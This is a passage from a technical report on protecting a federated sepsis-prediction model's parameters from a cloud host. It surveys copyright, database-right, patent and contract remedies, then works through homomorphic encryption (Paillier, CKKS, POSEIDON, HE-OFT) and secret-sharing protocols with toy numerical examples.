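Two courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model's parameters were copies of other people's works. Neither case was about rights in the parameters themselves. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court found GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that the parameters were a reproduction of them, even though the lyrics were stored only as probability values. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*,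 reports that the High Court found the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, so the model was not an "infringing copy".

The judges disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce the lyrics, while the London court had evidence that the weights stored no photographs. Both rulings may change on appeal. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI judgment is under appeal, although GEMA won a second Munich case, against the music generator Suno, in July 2026. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

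Neither ruling gives the model's owner any rights in the parameters. If the Munich view prevails and a host copies a language model that has memorised a song, the songwriter may have a copyright claim against the host, while the company that trained the model has none. The London court did not decide whether weights can themselves be protected by copyright.

### The EU database right

The EU also protects databases in which somebody has invested substantially, whether or not they are original. The maker can forbid others to extract or reuse all or a substantial part of the database. Copying a parameter file to another disk would clearly be extraction, and the hospitals would not have to show that they had kept the file secret. The Kluwer blog calls this right a strong candidate for protecting weights, but the French law firm Dreyfus, in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), says that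 a trained model is not a database in the required sense.

Dreyfus seems to have the stronger argument. The 1996 directive that created the right defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can access individually. Unlike a patient record, which means something on its own, a parameter of 0.44 means practically nothing without the others, and no one looks up a single parameter.

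The other problem is the kind of investment. The EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* that only investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents counts, not investment in creating them. The hospitals spent their money on training, which creates the parameters. They could reply that training obtains something already present in the records, much as a surveyor obtains measurements of a hill. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't solve the first problem.

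The database right belongs only to makers based in the EU, and the US has no equivalent. The hospitals might well have this right in their collections of patient records, but federated learning keeps those records away from the host.

### Patents

A patent is the only right that would also stop an imitator. If the hospitals held one on their method of predicting sepsis, they could enforce it against a host that ran a copy of the model, a clinic that rebuilt the model from its predictions, and a rival that developed the same method independently. They would only have to show that the other party used the claimed method.

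The owner cannot patent the parameter values themselves. In the US, bare numerical values fall outside the categories the patent statute covers. The European Patent Office treats models as mathematical methods, which are patentable only as part of a technical solution to a technical problem. In *Emotional Perception AI* (2026), the UK Supreme Court relaxed the threshold for what counts as an invention. It held that a neural network is a computer program, but that a claim can qualify if it also involves hardware such as a database or a network. The claim must still be new and inventive.

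A sepsis model trained by ordinary federated averaging would probably not qualify for a patent. In *AliveCor v Apple*, a US appeals court upheld a finding that it was obvious to apply machine learning to detecting irregular heartbeats, because others had already described its use on heart recordings. In *Recentive Analytics v Fox*, the same court held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent. The hospitals would need a real technical advance, and they would have to publish enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, which would make it harder to keep the model secret.

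### Three hospitals with one model

All of this assumes a clear owner, which a federated model often lacks. Duan (2023), in *Towards Open Federated Learning Platforms*, complains that ordinary federated learning treats data holders more as workers than as collaborators. Duan adopts four roles from the IEEE's standard: model user, coordinator, data owner and auditor. None of these is the model's owner, so the participants have to settle ownership by agreement.

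If the hospitals have not done so, the statutes help only a little. Under the EU directive, the holder of a trade secret is whoever lawfully controls it, and each hospital controls a copy. Under the DTSA, the owner is whoever has rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. Each hospital might therefore be able to sue by itself, but each might also be able to permit others to use the parameters. Suppose Hospital A is short of money and privately gives the host written permission to run a copy for its own business. When B and C sue, the host produces A's letter. B and C's main complaint may then be against A, and without a written agreement between the hospitals, that claim is uncertain too.

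The hosting contract raises a similar problem, because generally only those who signed it can sue for breach. If Hospital C opened the cloud account in its own name, the host could argue that it owes nothing to Hospitals A and B and that C lost only its own share of the fees.

The tidiest solution is a jointly owned company. Each hospital transfers its rights in the model to the company and receives a licence to use the model for its own patients. The company signs the contract with the host and brings any lawsuit.

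The agreement also has to provide for a hospital that leaves. If Hospital A had dropped out before the round of averaging described earlier, the shared parameter would have been

(300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 900 ≈ 0.47

instead of 0.44. After a hundred rounds nobody can correct the model like this, because every later value depends on what A contributed before. B and C would have to train again without A or keep using a model that still reflects its records. So A should agree from the start that the others may keep the model, and they should agree what share of the fees A keeps. A must also delete its copy and stay bound to secrecy. If its duty of secrecy ended with its membership, A could publish the parameters the next day, and no one would have a trade secret any more.

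### What the cloud contract adds

The owner can bring a claim in contract without establishing what parameters are in law, but has to show that the host agreed to a restriction, broke it and caused a loss. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence" for weights. It is the defence the owner controls best, but a contract does not bind an intruder or a stranger who buys the file from a dishonest technician.

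The big cloud providers' standard terms limit the provider's own access to customer data fairly well. Amazon Web Services has for years promised not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or obey the law. Google Cloud makes a similar promise about customer data. Both promises are broad enough to cover an uploaded model, and a host that ran the sepsis model for its own purposes would clearly break them.

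The terms are much less favorable to the owner on compensation. In recent versions, both companies limit their total liability to roughly what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Amazon's terms also exclude lost profits and the value of the customer's content, which together make up most of what a model owner would lose. Google's terms lift the limit for some claims, including infringement of the other party's intellectual property rights, which they define to include trade secrets. Some legal systems, including Germany's, do not let a company limit its liability in advance for its own deliberate wrongdoing. Customers who spend enough can negotiate these terms, but three hospitals with a small model may not spend enough.

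If the hospitals can negotiate, they should ask for a clause that names the parameters as confidential and forbids the host from running, fine-tuning or imitating the model for its own purposes. The clause should also cover backups and any company that rents machines to the host. Given xAI's experience, a duty to preserve access logs would be very useful, as would a higher limit on liability.

### An invented loss

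Suppose that the hospitals spent $2 million on the sepsis model, mostly on staff who prepared records and tested the results. Forty clinics each submit 100 records a day at $1 per prediction, which brings in

40 × 100 × 365 × $1 = $1.46 million a year.

The model is small, and the host charges $5,000 a month to run it. Somebody at the host copies the parameters, and a competing service built on the copy takes 40% of the business for three years. The hospitals lose

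0.4 × $1.46 million × 3 ≈ $1.75 million

in fees, from which a court would deduct whatever they saved by serving fewer predictions. They cannot add the $2 million they spent on training, because the fees were supposed to pay for that.

A limit of twelve months' charges comes to $60,000, about 3% of the lost fees. Under terms like Amazon's, which exclude lost revenue, the hospitals might struggle to recover even that in contract. Terms like Google's remove the limit if the hospitals can prove that the host itself misused a trade secret, in which case they could claim the full $1.75 million. If the lawsuit costs them $1 million that they cannot recover, it is worth bringing only if their chance of winning is better than about 57%. If the thief was an intruder and the host was only careless, that exception probably does not apply, and the hospitals could recover at most $60,000.

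## Serving predictions from encrypted parameters

A lawsuit may recover only a small part of what the hospitals lose, so they would do better to upload parameters that the host cannot read. Disk encryption protects the parameters only in storage, but homomorphic encryption also keeps them encrypted in the host's memory and GPUs while the service is running. The host adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer without ever needing the key.

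### Computing a score without reading the weights

Take a small model that multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 3 and adds up the results. For a patient whose inputs are 4, 5 and 1, the score is

(2 × 4) + (−1 × 5) + (3 × 1) = 6.

The host can compute this 6 without learning the weights if the hospitals encrypt them with an additively homomorphic scheme, which lets anyone combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum. Anyone can then multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted whole number, since 4 × 2 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2.

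Pascal Paillier published the best-known scheme of this kind in 1999. The key holder picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number m, the hospitals choose a random r and compute

$$\text{Enc}(m) = (1 + nm)\, r^n \bmod n^2$$

where "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². Multiplying two encryptions adds the numbers inside them, because

$$(1 + na)(1 + nb) = 1 + n(a+b) + n^2ab$$

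and the last term leaves no remainder. The random r matters too. Without it, the host could encrypt every likely weight and see which result matched.

With the toy primes 3 and 5, n is 15 and n² is 225. Numbers wrap around at 15, so −1 becomes 14. If the hospitals happen to choose 2, 4 and 7 for r, the three weights encrypt to 158, 139 and 28. The host raises each of these to the power of the patient's input and multiplies:

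158⁴ × 139⁵ × 28¹ mod 225 = 37

The host can't tell what number the 37 encrypts. The key holder, who knows the primes, raises 37 to the power 4 (the smallest number that both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1 divide) and, with wrapping, gets 136. Then (136 − 1) / 15 = 9, and the decrypted value is 6, the only number below 15 that gives 9 when multiplied by 4, again with wrapping. A real n has over 600 digits so that its two prime factors are hard to find, since anyone who finds them can decrypt.

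This is enough for a logistic model, whose only other step is to turn the score into a probability, which the clinic can do itself. But the host needs the patient's inputs unencrypted, because the scheme cannot multiply one encrypted number by another. The scheme also can't run a neural network, because the hidden layers need operations other than weighted sums.

### How CKKS runs a neural network

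Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. Most work on encrypted machine learning now uses CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It handles decimal numbers approximately, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors.

Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, give a good outline of the scheme. CKKS packs a whole row of numbers into one ciphertext (an encrypted message), with each number in its own slot, and every operation acts on all the slots at once. There are only three operations: adding, multiplying and rotating the row. The three-input score, with a zero to fill the fourth slot, goes like this:

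| Step | Contents of the slots |
|---|---|
| Multiply (2, −1, 3, 0) by (4, 5, 1, 0) | (8, −5, 3, 0) |
| Rotate by two and add to the previous row | (11, −5, 11, −5) |
| Rotate by one and add to the previous row | (6, 6, 6, 6) |

The host sees none of these numbers, and this time the inputs can be encrypted as well. In practice, a ciphertext has thousands of slots, so one multiplication can process thousands of values at once.

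The security of CKKS depends on a small amount of random noise in every ciphertext. Calculation makes the noise grow, and each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels. When the levels run out, the host has to restore them by bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertext without revealing its contents. Bootstrapping accounts for much of the computation in encrypted inference, and a large network needs it many times. Jayashankar and colleagues were the first to do it in under ten milliseconds on GPUs.

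Functions such as ReLU cause a different problem. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, which requires a comparison, and CKKS has no comparison operation. Designers use a polynomial instead, because a polynomial needs only addition and multiplication. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic by least squares is roughly

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \approx 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x^2$$

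At x = 0.5, the polynomial gives 0.46 where ReLU gives 0.5, which is probably close enough for a network. At x = −4, it gives 5.6 where ReLU gives 0, which would ruin the prediction. Designers therefore have to keep the network's internal values within a known range or use a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels.

### Encrypted inputs do not mean encrypted parameters

Papers on "encrypted inference" usually describe encrypting only the user's input. *Fiona* (2026) sets out the standard arrangement, in which the client encrypts its input and later decrypts the prediction, while the server holds "plaintext weights" that it can read. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) starts from the same arrangement. This arrangement, like Talaria's masks, hides the users' data from the host but not the model.

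| What the owner and user encrypt | Can the host read the parameters? | Can the host read the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Yes | No |
| Parameters only | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

In 2016, Ran Gilad-Bachrach, Nathan Dowlin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, presented CryptoNets, the system that made encrypted inference well known. Their network read encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and could make about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. It squared numbers instead of applying ReLU, which is hard to compute on encrypted data. The server processed the images only in encrypted form, but it held the network's weights unencrypted.

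A cloud described as "untrusted" may still be able to read the model's parameters. *PRICE* (2026), for example, describes an "untrusted cloud" that classifies encrypted image features using classifier weights it can read, so the encryption protects the images but not the model. Jayashankar and colleagues state explicitly that the server holds the weights in plaintext and that model stealing is out of scope.

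*FAME* (2025) describes the hospitals' situation almost exactly. An outside model provider uploads an encrypted model to a cloud, which runs it on encrypted inputs from various data owners. The paper notes that most efforts to speed up homomorphic encryption have left the model unencrypted.

Encrypting both the parameters and the input takes more computation than encrypting only one of them. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more work than the other operations, partly because the product has extra components that a further step must remove. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) found that applying a single encrypted layer took 39.0 milliseconds on an encrypted input and 5.4 milliseconds on a readable one. This roughly sevenfold slowdown is tolerable for one layer, but the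 method is already slow without it.

### Who can decrypt

Giving the clinics the decryption key would let them read their own predictions without help, but it would also let a single dishonest clinic work with the host, which has the encrypted parameters, to decrypt the whole model. The hospitals would have to trust all forty of these customers not to do so.

If only the hospitals have the key, the host must send them every encrypted prediction to decrypt and pass on. The service therefore stops if their key server fails, but the hospitals can count the predictions they decrypt. A host that secretly ran the sepsis model for its own health business would get encrypted risks it couldn't read, and so would anyone who copied the parameter file from a forgotten backup.

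The hospitals would see every patient's risk this way, unless the clinic disguised it. The clinic could have the host add a random number, such as 417, to the encrypted 6. The hospitals would decrypt 423, and the clinic would subtract 417. This protects the patient, but the hospitals no longer know what they are decrypting, which is a problem if the host is dishonest.

There is also the matter of which hospital keeps the key, since whoever has it can decrypt the model alone. The usual solution is to split it. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair, c₀ and c₁, and the secret key s recovers the message m like this:

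$$c_0 + c_1 s \approx m$$

Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, the hospitals' shares of s are 3, 5 and 9, and the host has the pair (326, 40). Hospital A computes 40 × 3 = 120, Hospital B gets 200 and Hospital C gets 360. Then

326 + 120 + 200 + 360 = 1,006,

which wraps around to 6. Nobody ever had to add the shares up to get the full key, 17. In this toy version anyone could divide A's 120 by 40 and learn its share. In the real scheme, long polynomials take the place of the single numbers, and each hospital adds a small random error to what it sends, which prevents this.

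The hospitals can use a key switch to keep the answer from whoever does the adding. Each hospital cancels its part of the old key and adds a contribution made with the clinic's public key. The result is an encryption of the same 6 that only the clinic can decrypt. The hospitals still have to take part in every prediction, but none of them sees the answer.

### POSEIDON, from training to prediction

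Serving predictions from encrypted parameters protects them only if the host doesn't already have a readable copy, and a host that also ran the training normally has one. *Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed with consortia of hospitals in mind. The system avoids this problem by encrypting the model before training begins and never decrypting it. It uses CKKS with a key split among the participants, all of whom must help to decrypt anything.

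1. The participants agree on the network's layers, the polynomial substitutes, the learning rate and the number of rounds. Each creates its own share of the secret key, and together they produce one public key. One participant chooses random starting weights and encrypts them.
2. That participant sends the encrypted weights to the others. Each runs its own records through the network and works out how the weights should change. The records are readable on the participant's own machine, but the weights and the proposed changes are encrypted.
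3. The participants add up their encrypted changes, passing subtotals from one to the next.
4. The leading participant applies the average change to the encrypted weights and starts the next round.
5. After the last round, a user encrypts an input with the public key. One participant runs it through the network, and all of them then switch the encrypted answer to the user's key.

When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the participants refresh it together. Each adds a secret mask and uses its share of the key to help produce a fresh encryption, and the masks then cancel out. Sav and colleagues say this is several orders of magnitude more efficient than ordinary bootstrapping. But each refresh requires a round of messages between all the participants, during prediction as well as training.

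They tested the system with ten participants on small networks of two or three layers with 64 units each:

| Data | One participant alone | All data pooled, no encryption | POSEIDON | Training time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.9% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 91 s | 0.21 s |
| Epileptic seizures | 89.9% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 852 s | 0.30 s |
| Credit card defaults | 79.6% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 517 s | 0.26 s |
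| Handwritten digits | 87.8% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 5,283 s | 0.38 s |

The model is more accurate than one a participant could train alone and somewhat less accurate than one trained on the pooled data. On the digits, ordinary federated training with the same polynomial substitutes reached 90.6%, so most of the loss comes from the substitutes and from splitting the data, and little comes from the encryption.

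These are good results for a hospital-sized problem, but the test computers were connected by a network with a delay of only 0.17 milliseconds. The delay between hospitals in different cities might be a hundred times longer, and it would slow every joint refresh. Larger neural networks also take far longer to train. For 50 participants and a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, Sav and colleagues extrapolated a training time of 175 hours, for an accuracy of 51.8%.

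With POSEIDON, neither the host, the aggregator nor any hospital has a readable copy of the finished model, so none of them could leak it alone. The security proof assumes that participants follow the protocol, and it holds even if all but one pool what they have seen. POSEIDON has no rented host, but a participant needs only public material for its own part in computing a prediction, so a host could presumably do this instead. The hospitals would still have to stay online for the refreshes and the key switch, and if Hospital B's server went down, the service would stop.

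The user gets the full list of scores, so POSEIDON does nothing against query extraction.

### Two designs from October 2026

Keeping a model encrypted throughout training also hides it from the people training it. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) criticises POSEIDON because participants cannot easily tell when the model is good enough to stop, or whether one of them is spoiling it with bad data. The paper proposes training under encryption but occasionally decrypting a copy to which the server has added random noise. Differential privacy, the theory behind this, uses a number ε to measure how much one participant's data can affect what others see. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. On a set of handwritten characters, the method with a single noisy release at the end had an estimated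 ε of 4.32 and a test loss (a measure of error) of 1.09. Adding noise in every round without encryption was worse on both measures, at 7.26 and 2.37.

This protects the training data well but does not protect the model from a host. At the end, the participants decrypt and release a noisy version of the model, which Yıldırım and colleagues assume is "in cleartext form" when people use it. A host that runs this version can copy it, noise included, and the copy will predict exactly as well as the one the hospitals are selling.

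HE-OFT, the system of Kanpak and colleagues, keeps a model's last layer, the classifier head, encrypted while the model is in use. It starts from a large public model, such as the language model RoBERTa, and adapts it to a new task. Each participant fine-tunes the model unencrypted on its own machine, then encrypts its changes to the head and uploads them once. The server merges the encrypted changes into a shared head that no one ever decrypts. The rest of the model stays readable, but this reveals little because anyone can download the public model and each participant keeps its other adjustments to itself.

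To get a prediction, a participant runs its text through the public model on its own computer, encrypts the 768 features that the model outputs, and sends them to the server. The server multiplies the features by the encrypted head to get a score for each class, then finds the highest score without decrypting anything and produces an encrypted label. The participants then switch the label to the key of the participant that requested it.

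The server could answer much faster by returning the scores, but the head is a linear layer, and 769 answers with exact scores would be enough to work it out. Kanpak and colleagues found that making a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time takes 16 to 260 times as many queries when the server returns only labels. Returning only the label is slow because finding the largest of several encrypted numbers takes many comparisons, each of which needs a long polynomial. On one processor core, a query that returns scores takes 2.6 seconds, while one that returns only the label takes 443 seconds with four classes and 1,713 with a hundred. They project that label-only queries would take 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU.

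Predictions from the encrypted merged model were 61% to 79% accurate on five tasks, compared with 20% to 48% for a participant working alone. The encrypted model achieved 85% to 96% of the accuracy it would have if the participants decrypted it.

A consortium's outside customers can get much worse predictions because they lack the participants' private adjustments to the public model. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, the shared head reached 69% when each participant used its own adjusted model, but only 21% with the plain public model, which is all a clinic outside the consortium would have. On three of the five tasks, however, the plain model did better.

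HE-OFT's security proof also requires more random error in the decryption messages than the tested version used. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that about half a million repetitions of the same query could expose the secret key to someone who also controlled the server. They recommend adding more error and refusing duplicate queries. Both measures add little overhead, but a consortium would have to know to take them.

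### Hosts that do not follow the protocol

The proofs for POSEIDON and HE-OFT show that the model is protected if the host performs the correct computation. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) show that a malicious host working with a client can recover the parameters through the results it returns, and that the model's provider would not notice even if decryption required both the client's key and the provider's.

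In the proposed defence, the provider checks the results before it finishes decrypting them. It reserves some slots in each ciphertext for test calculations whose answers it knows, and shuffles them among the client's slots. The host cannot tell which slots hold tests, so it risks corrupting a test answer whenever it tampers with a result.

The provider then multiplies every number in the results by a secret random factor and helps the client decrypt these disguised results. The client sends back a hash of the test results, a short code from which the provider cannot work out the numbers, so the provider doesn't learn the client's prediction while checking them. If the hash matches the provider's own calculation, the provider reveals the factors and the client can read its prediction. Otherwise the provider stops.

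With d ordinary slots and m test slots, the chance of stealing k parameters unnoticed is at most

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+m}\right)^k$$

plus a negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. Sperling and Kulkarni take a model with 32,768 parameters and ciphertexts with 1,024 slots, two of which hold tests. The formula gives 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸, and the tests use up only 0.2% of the capacity.

That tiny number is the chance of stealing every one of the 32,768 parameters. A thief who needs fewer has much better odds. A logistic sepsis model has 41 parameters, and with two test slots the bound is

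(1,022 / 1,024)⁴¹ ≈ 92%.

The hospitals could use half of the slots for tests, which would cut the chance of undetected cheating to about one in two trillion but halve the capacity. The check therefore adds little overhead for large models and a lot for small ones. It also doesn't work with calculations that rotate the slots, which rules out the method in the table above and many like it. When a test fails, the provider knows that either the host or the client cheated, but not which.

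Kanpak and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. A participant who helps to decrypt a ciphertext cannot tell what it contains; if it could, the encryption would not be secure. Any system in which the participants decrypt whatever the server presents therefore needs either an honest server or some evidence of where the ciphertext came from. Someone could repeat each calculation and compare the results bit by bit, but a consortium that did this for every query would have little reason to rent a host. Alternatively, the server could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that it ran the right calculation and reveal nothing else. HE-OFT includes neither repeated calculations nor zero-knowledge proofs.

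Homomorphic encryption with a split key is therefore weakest against an intruder who replaces the host's software and has a customer account.

### Speed and cost in 2026

Encrypted inference has become much faster, but the fastest results are for models whose parameters the host can read. The best recent figures come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose software automatically divides an encrypted calculation among several GPUs. On a single A100 GPU, it ran BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. On eight newer GPUs, it took under five seconds. In all of these runs, the software multiplied encrypted inputs by unencrypted weights.

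| System | Calculation | Hardware | Time | Parameters encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 8 H100 GPUs | 4.94 s | No |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 private tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s | No |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama3-8B, reading the prompt | Several GPUs | 43 s | No |
| Sav and colleagues | Three-layer digit reader | 10 servers | 0.38 s | Yes |
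| Kanpak and colleagues | One layer, returning scores | 1 processor core | 2.6 s | Yes |
| Kanpak and colleagues | One layer, returning one of four labels | 1 processor core | 443 s | Yes |

The hardware differs too much for a fair comparison, but Llama-3-8B has eight billion parameters, while the encrypted layer in HE-OFT has about 3,000 when there are four classes. The Llama times cover only the reading of the prompt, and the model would then need more time for each token (a word or part of one) it writes. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models offered as a service, finds that most tests of cryptographic inference use models no larger than about the size of BERT, and that the delays are still orders of magnitude longer than without encryption.

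Encrypting the weights of a large model would make this worse, and memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama3-8B needs 112 terabytes once its unencrypted weights are in the form that CKKS requires. They cut such requirements about a hundredfold by exploiting regular patterns in that form. Encrypted weights look random, so this compression probably would not work on them. Special hardware could help with the arithmetic. *FAME* reports that its programmable chip multiplies two encrypted matrices 221 times faster on average than ordinary processors.

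Whether encrypted serving is practical for the sepsis service depends mostly on the size of the model. Forty clinics with 100 records each need 4,000 predictions a day. At POSEIDON's 0.38 seconds per prediction, the day's work would take about 25 minutes of computing, and a doctor would barely notice the wait for each result. At HE-OFT's 443 seconds, it would keep 21 processor cores busy all day, which is affordable, but a clinic would wait more than seven minutes for each label. If the hospitals had built their service on Llama-3-8B, reading 4,000 records of 128 tokens would occupy the eight GPUs in You and colleagues' test for 24 hours a day, and the host could still read the weights.

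## Splitting the parameters among servers that do not collude

Secret sharing avoids the heavy arithmetic on ciphertexts that makes encrypted serving slow. The hospitals split each parameter into random-looking pieces and distribute them among two or more servers, which compute on the pieces with ordinary additions and multiplications. The servers have to exchange messages throughout every prediction, and the hospitals have to trust that nobody will ever combine the pieces.

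### Multiplying numbers that no server can read

Suppose a weight is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 97. The hospitals pick a random number below 97, say 40, for Server 1. Server 2 gets 64, because 40 + 64 = 104, which wraps around to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. Server 1 knows its 40, but the weight could still be any number from 0 to 96, since each corresponds to exactly one possible share at Server 2, and all are equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas CKKS is safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it.

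Adding two shared numbers takes no messages, because each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder, since the product mixes one server's shares with the other's. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, is a multiplication triple: random numbers a and b and their product c, which somebody prepares and splits before the query arrives. The servers then rely on the identity

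$$wx = c + (w-a)\,b + (x-b)\,a + (w-a)(x-b)$$

Take the weight w = 7, a patient's value x = 5 and the triple (3, 4, 12). The servers tell each other their shares of w − a and x − b, which opens the numbers 4 and 1. The product is then 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. The servers do this sum on shares, so neither of them sees the 7, the 5 or the 35:

| Number | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
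| w | 40 | 64 | 7 |
| x | 90 | 12 | 5 |
| a | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| b | 20 | 81 | 4 |
| c | 30 | 79 | 12 |
| w − a (opened) | 87 | 14 | 4 |
| x − b (opened) | 70 | 28 | 1 |
| wx | 67 | 65 | 35 |

In the last row, Server 1 computes 30 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 50 + 4 × 1 = 164, which wraps around to 67. Server 2 does the same with its own column but leaves out the 4 × 1, because only one server should add it.

The opened 4 is harmless because neither server knows the random 3 used to mask the weight. If the same 3 also masked a weight of 9, the servers would open 4 and 6 and learn that the second weight is larger by 2. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes the same leak for masks in its own system, which therefore uses a fresh mask for every value.

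Whoever prepares the triples is also a risk, because anyone who knows that a is 3 and sees the opened 4 can work out the weight. The hospitals could prepare the triples without endangering the model, which they already know. But they would also know b, and if they saw the opened 1, they could work out the patient's value.

ReLU is harder to compute on shares than multiplication because it depends on whether a number is negative. If numbers wrap around at 97, −3 is stored as 94. When Server 1 holds 40, the result is 3 if Server 2 holds 60 and −3 if it holds 54, so Server 1's share alone doesn't reveal the sign. To find it, the servers must process the binary digits of their shares together, because a carry from a low digit can change a high one. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which multiplying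 by a whole matrix of weights takes one round of messages, while the number of rounds for a ReLU grows with the logarithm of the number of binary digits.

A garbled circuit reduces these rounds to a few. One server writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts every gate's table of inputs and outputs. The other server evaluates the circuit without learning what the signals mean. However, the encrypted tables are large.

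### Whom the survey's fourteen protocols hide the model from

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2023 survey described the curious host, answer the threat with a table of fourteen protocols for "secure federated inference". They write that the model provider deploys the model to the cloud "encrypted or publicly", which makes all the difference to an owner worried about theft. In thirteen of the fourteen, whoever runs the server can read the parameters:

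| Protocols | Who computes | Who can read the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets, CryptoDL, THE-X, Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp | A server, on the user's encrypted input (some with the user's help) | The server |
| MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi, CrypTFlow2, Cheetah, SIRNN, DeepSecure, XONN | A server and the user, together | The server |
| Chameleon | A server and the user, with random numbers from a helper | The server |
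| Astra | Three servers with shares of the model | Only the owner |

MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah follow the usual two-party design. The server holds the parameters unencrypted, the user holds the input, and the protocol hides each from the other party. This would suit the hospitals if they ran the server on their own hardware, but the host of a rented machine could copy the parameters. One of the two parties is the user's own computer, so these protocols do not split a model between hosts, although the survey lists them under "two servers".

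Astra does stop a curious host. The owner splits the model among three servers, and the user splits the query among the same three. Astra supports linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, so it could run a logistic regression model for sepsis but not a neural network. The survey also cites SecureBiNN, which is not in its table and which splits a neural network with binary weights among three servers.

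Newer work mostly keeps the two-party design. *SecMoE* (2026) describes current two-party protocols as letting the server compute with its "plaintext model weight". *SHAFT*, by Kei and Chow, labels its two parties "Querier" and "Model Owner", and *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) defines private inference as hiding the parameters from users. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, by Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), reviews 62 systems for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It counts 49 that protect both the input and the model, but defines model privacy as hiding the weights from the client. Only six of the 62 use several servers as the computing parties, and another six use a helper.

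### Designs that split the model

The survey's better defenses against theft are in its table on training. SecureML, ABY3, SecureNN and Falcon let data owners send shares of their data to several cloud servers, which train a model without seeing it. These servers can then make predictions using their shares of the trained model.

In SecureML, which Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang presented in 2017, two servers use precomputed triples for multiplication and garbled circuits for comparisons. Preparing the triples was a serious bottleneck. *PrivEdge* (Shamsabadi, Gascón and colleagues, 2020) puts the preparation for training a network with two hidden layers at about three days on two large Amazon machines. Predictions took less than five seconds in total.

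ABY3, from 2018, does not need triples for ordinary multiplication because it gives each of three servers two of the three pieces of every number. Suppose 7 is split into 40, 30 and 34. One server holds 40 and 30, another 30 and 34, and another 34 and 40. Multiplying two numbers split this way requires nine products, each of a piece of one number and a piece of the other, and at least one server holds both pieces for each product. Each server calculates three of the products and sends one masked total to a neighbour. Zhang and colleagues report that ABY3 trained a neural network 55,000 times faster than SecureML, but the hospitals have to trust that no two of the three servers collude.

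SecureNN gives shares to only two servers, while a third supplies random numbers and helps with comparisons. The third server has no share of the model, but it knows the masks, so it could unmask the weights by colluding with either of the others. Falcon combines ideas from ABY3 and SecureNN and can handle VGG16, a 16-layer network for recognising images.

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed PrivEdge for participants who do not want to reveal their parameters to the service provider. Each participant trains a small network on its own images and splits the parameters between the provider and an independent "regulator". To classify a new image, the two servers run it through every participant's network and choose the network that reproduces it best. Each network took 7 to 16 seconds per image, after 34 to 60 seconds of preparation. The provider never gets a readable copy of the parameters from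 training, but PrivEdge keeps the participants' networks separate and the hospitals want a single model, so they couldn't use it as it stands.

They could, however, split the aggregation itself. In the earlier example, the hospitals contribute 20, 120 and 300 to the total for one parameter, and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. Each hospital splits its number between two servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
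|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 613 | 407 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 250 | 870 | 120 |
| Hospital C | 941 | 359 | 300 |
| Total | 804 | 636 | 440 |

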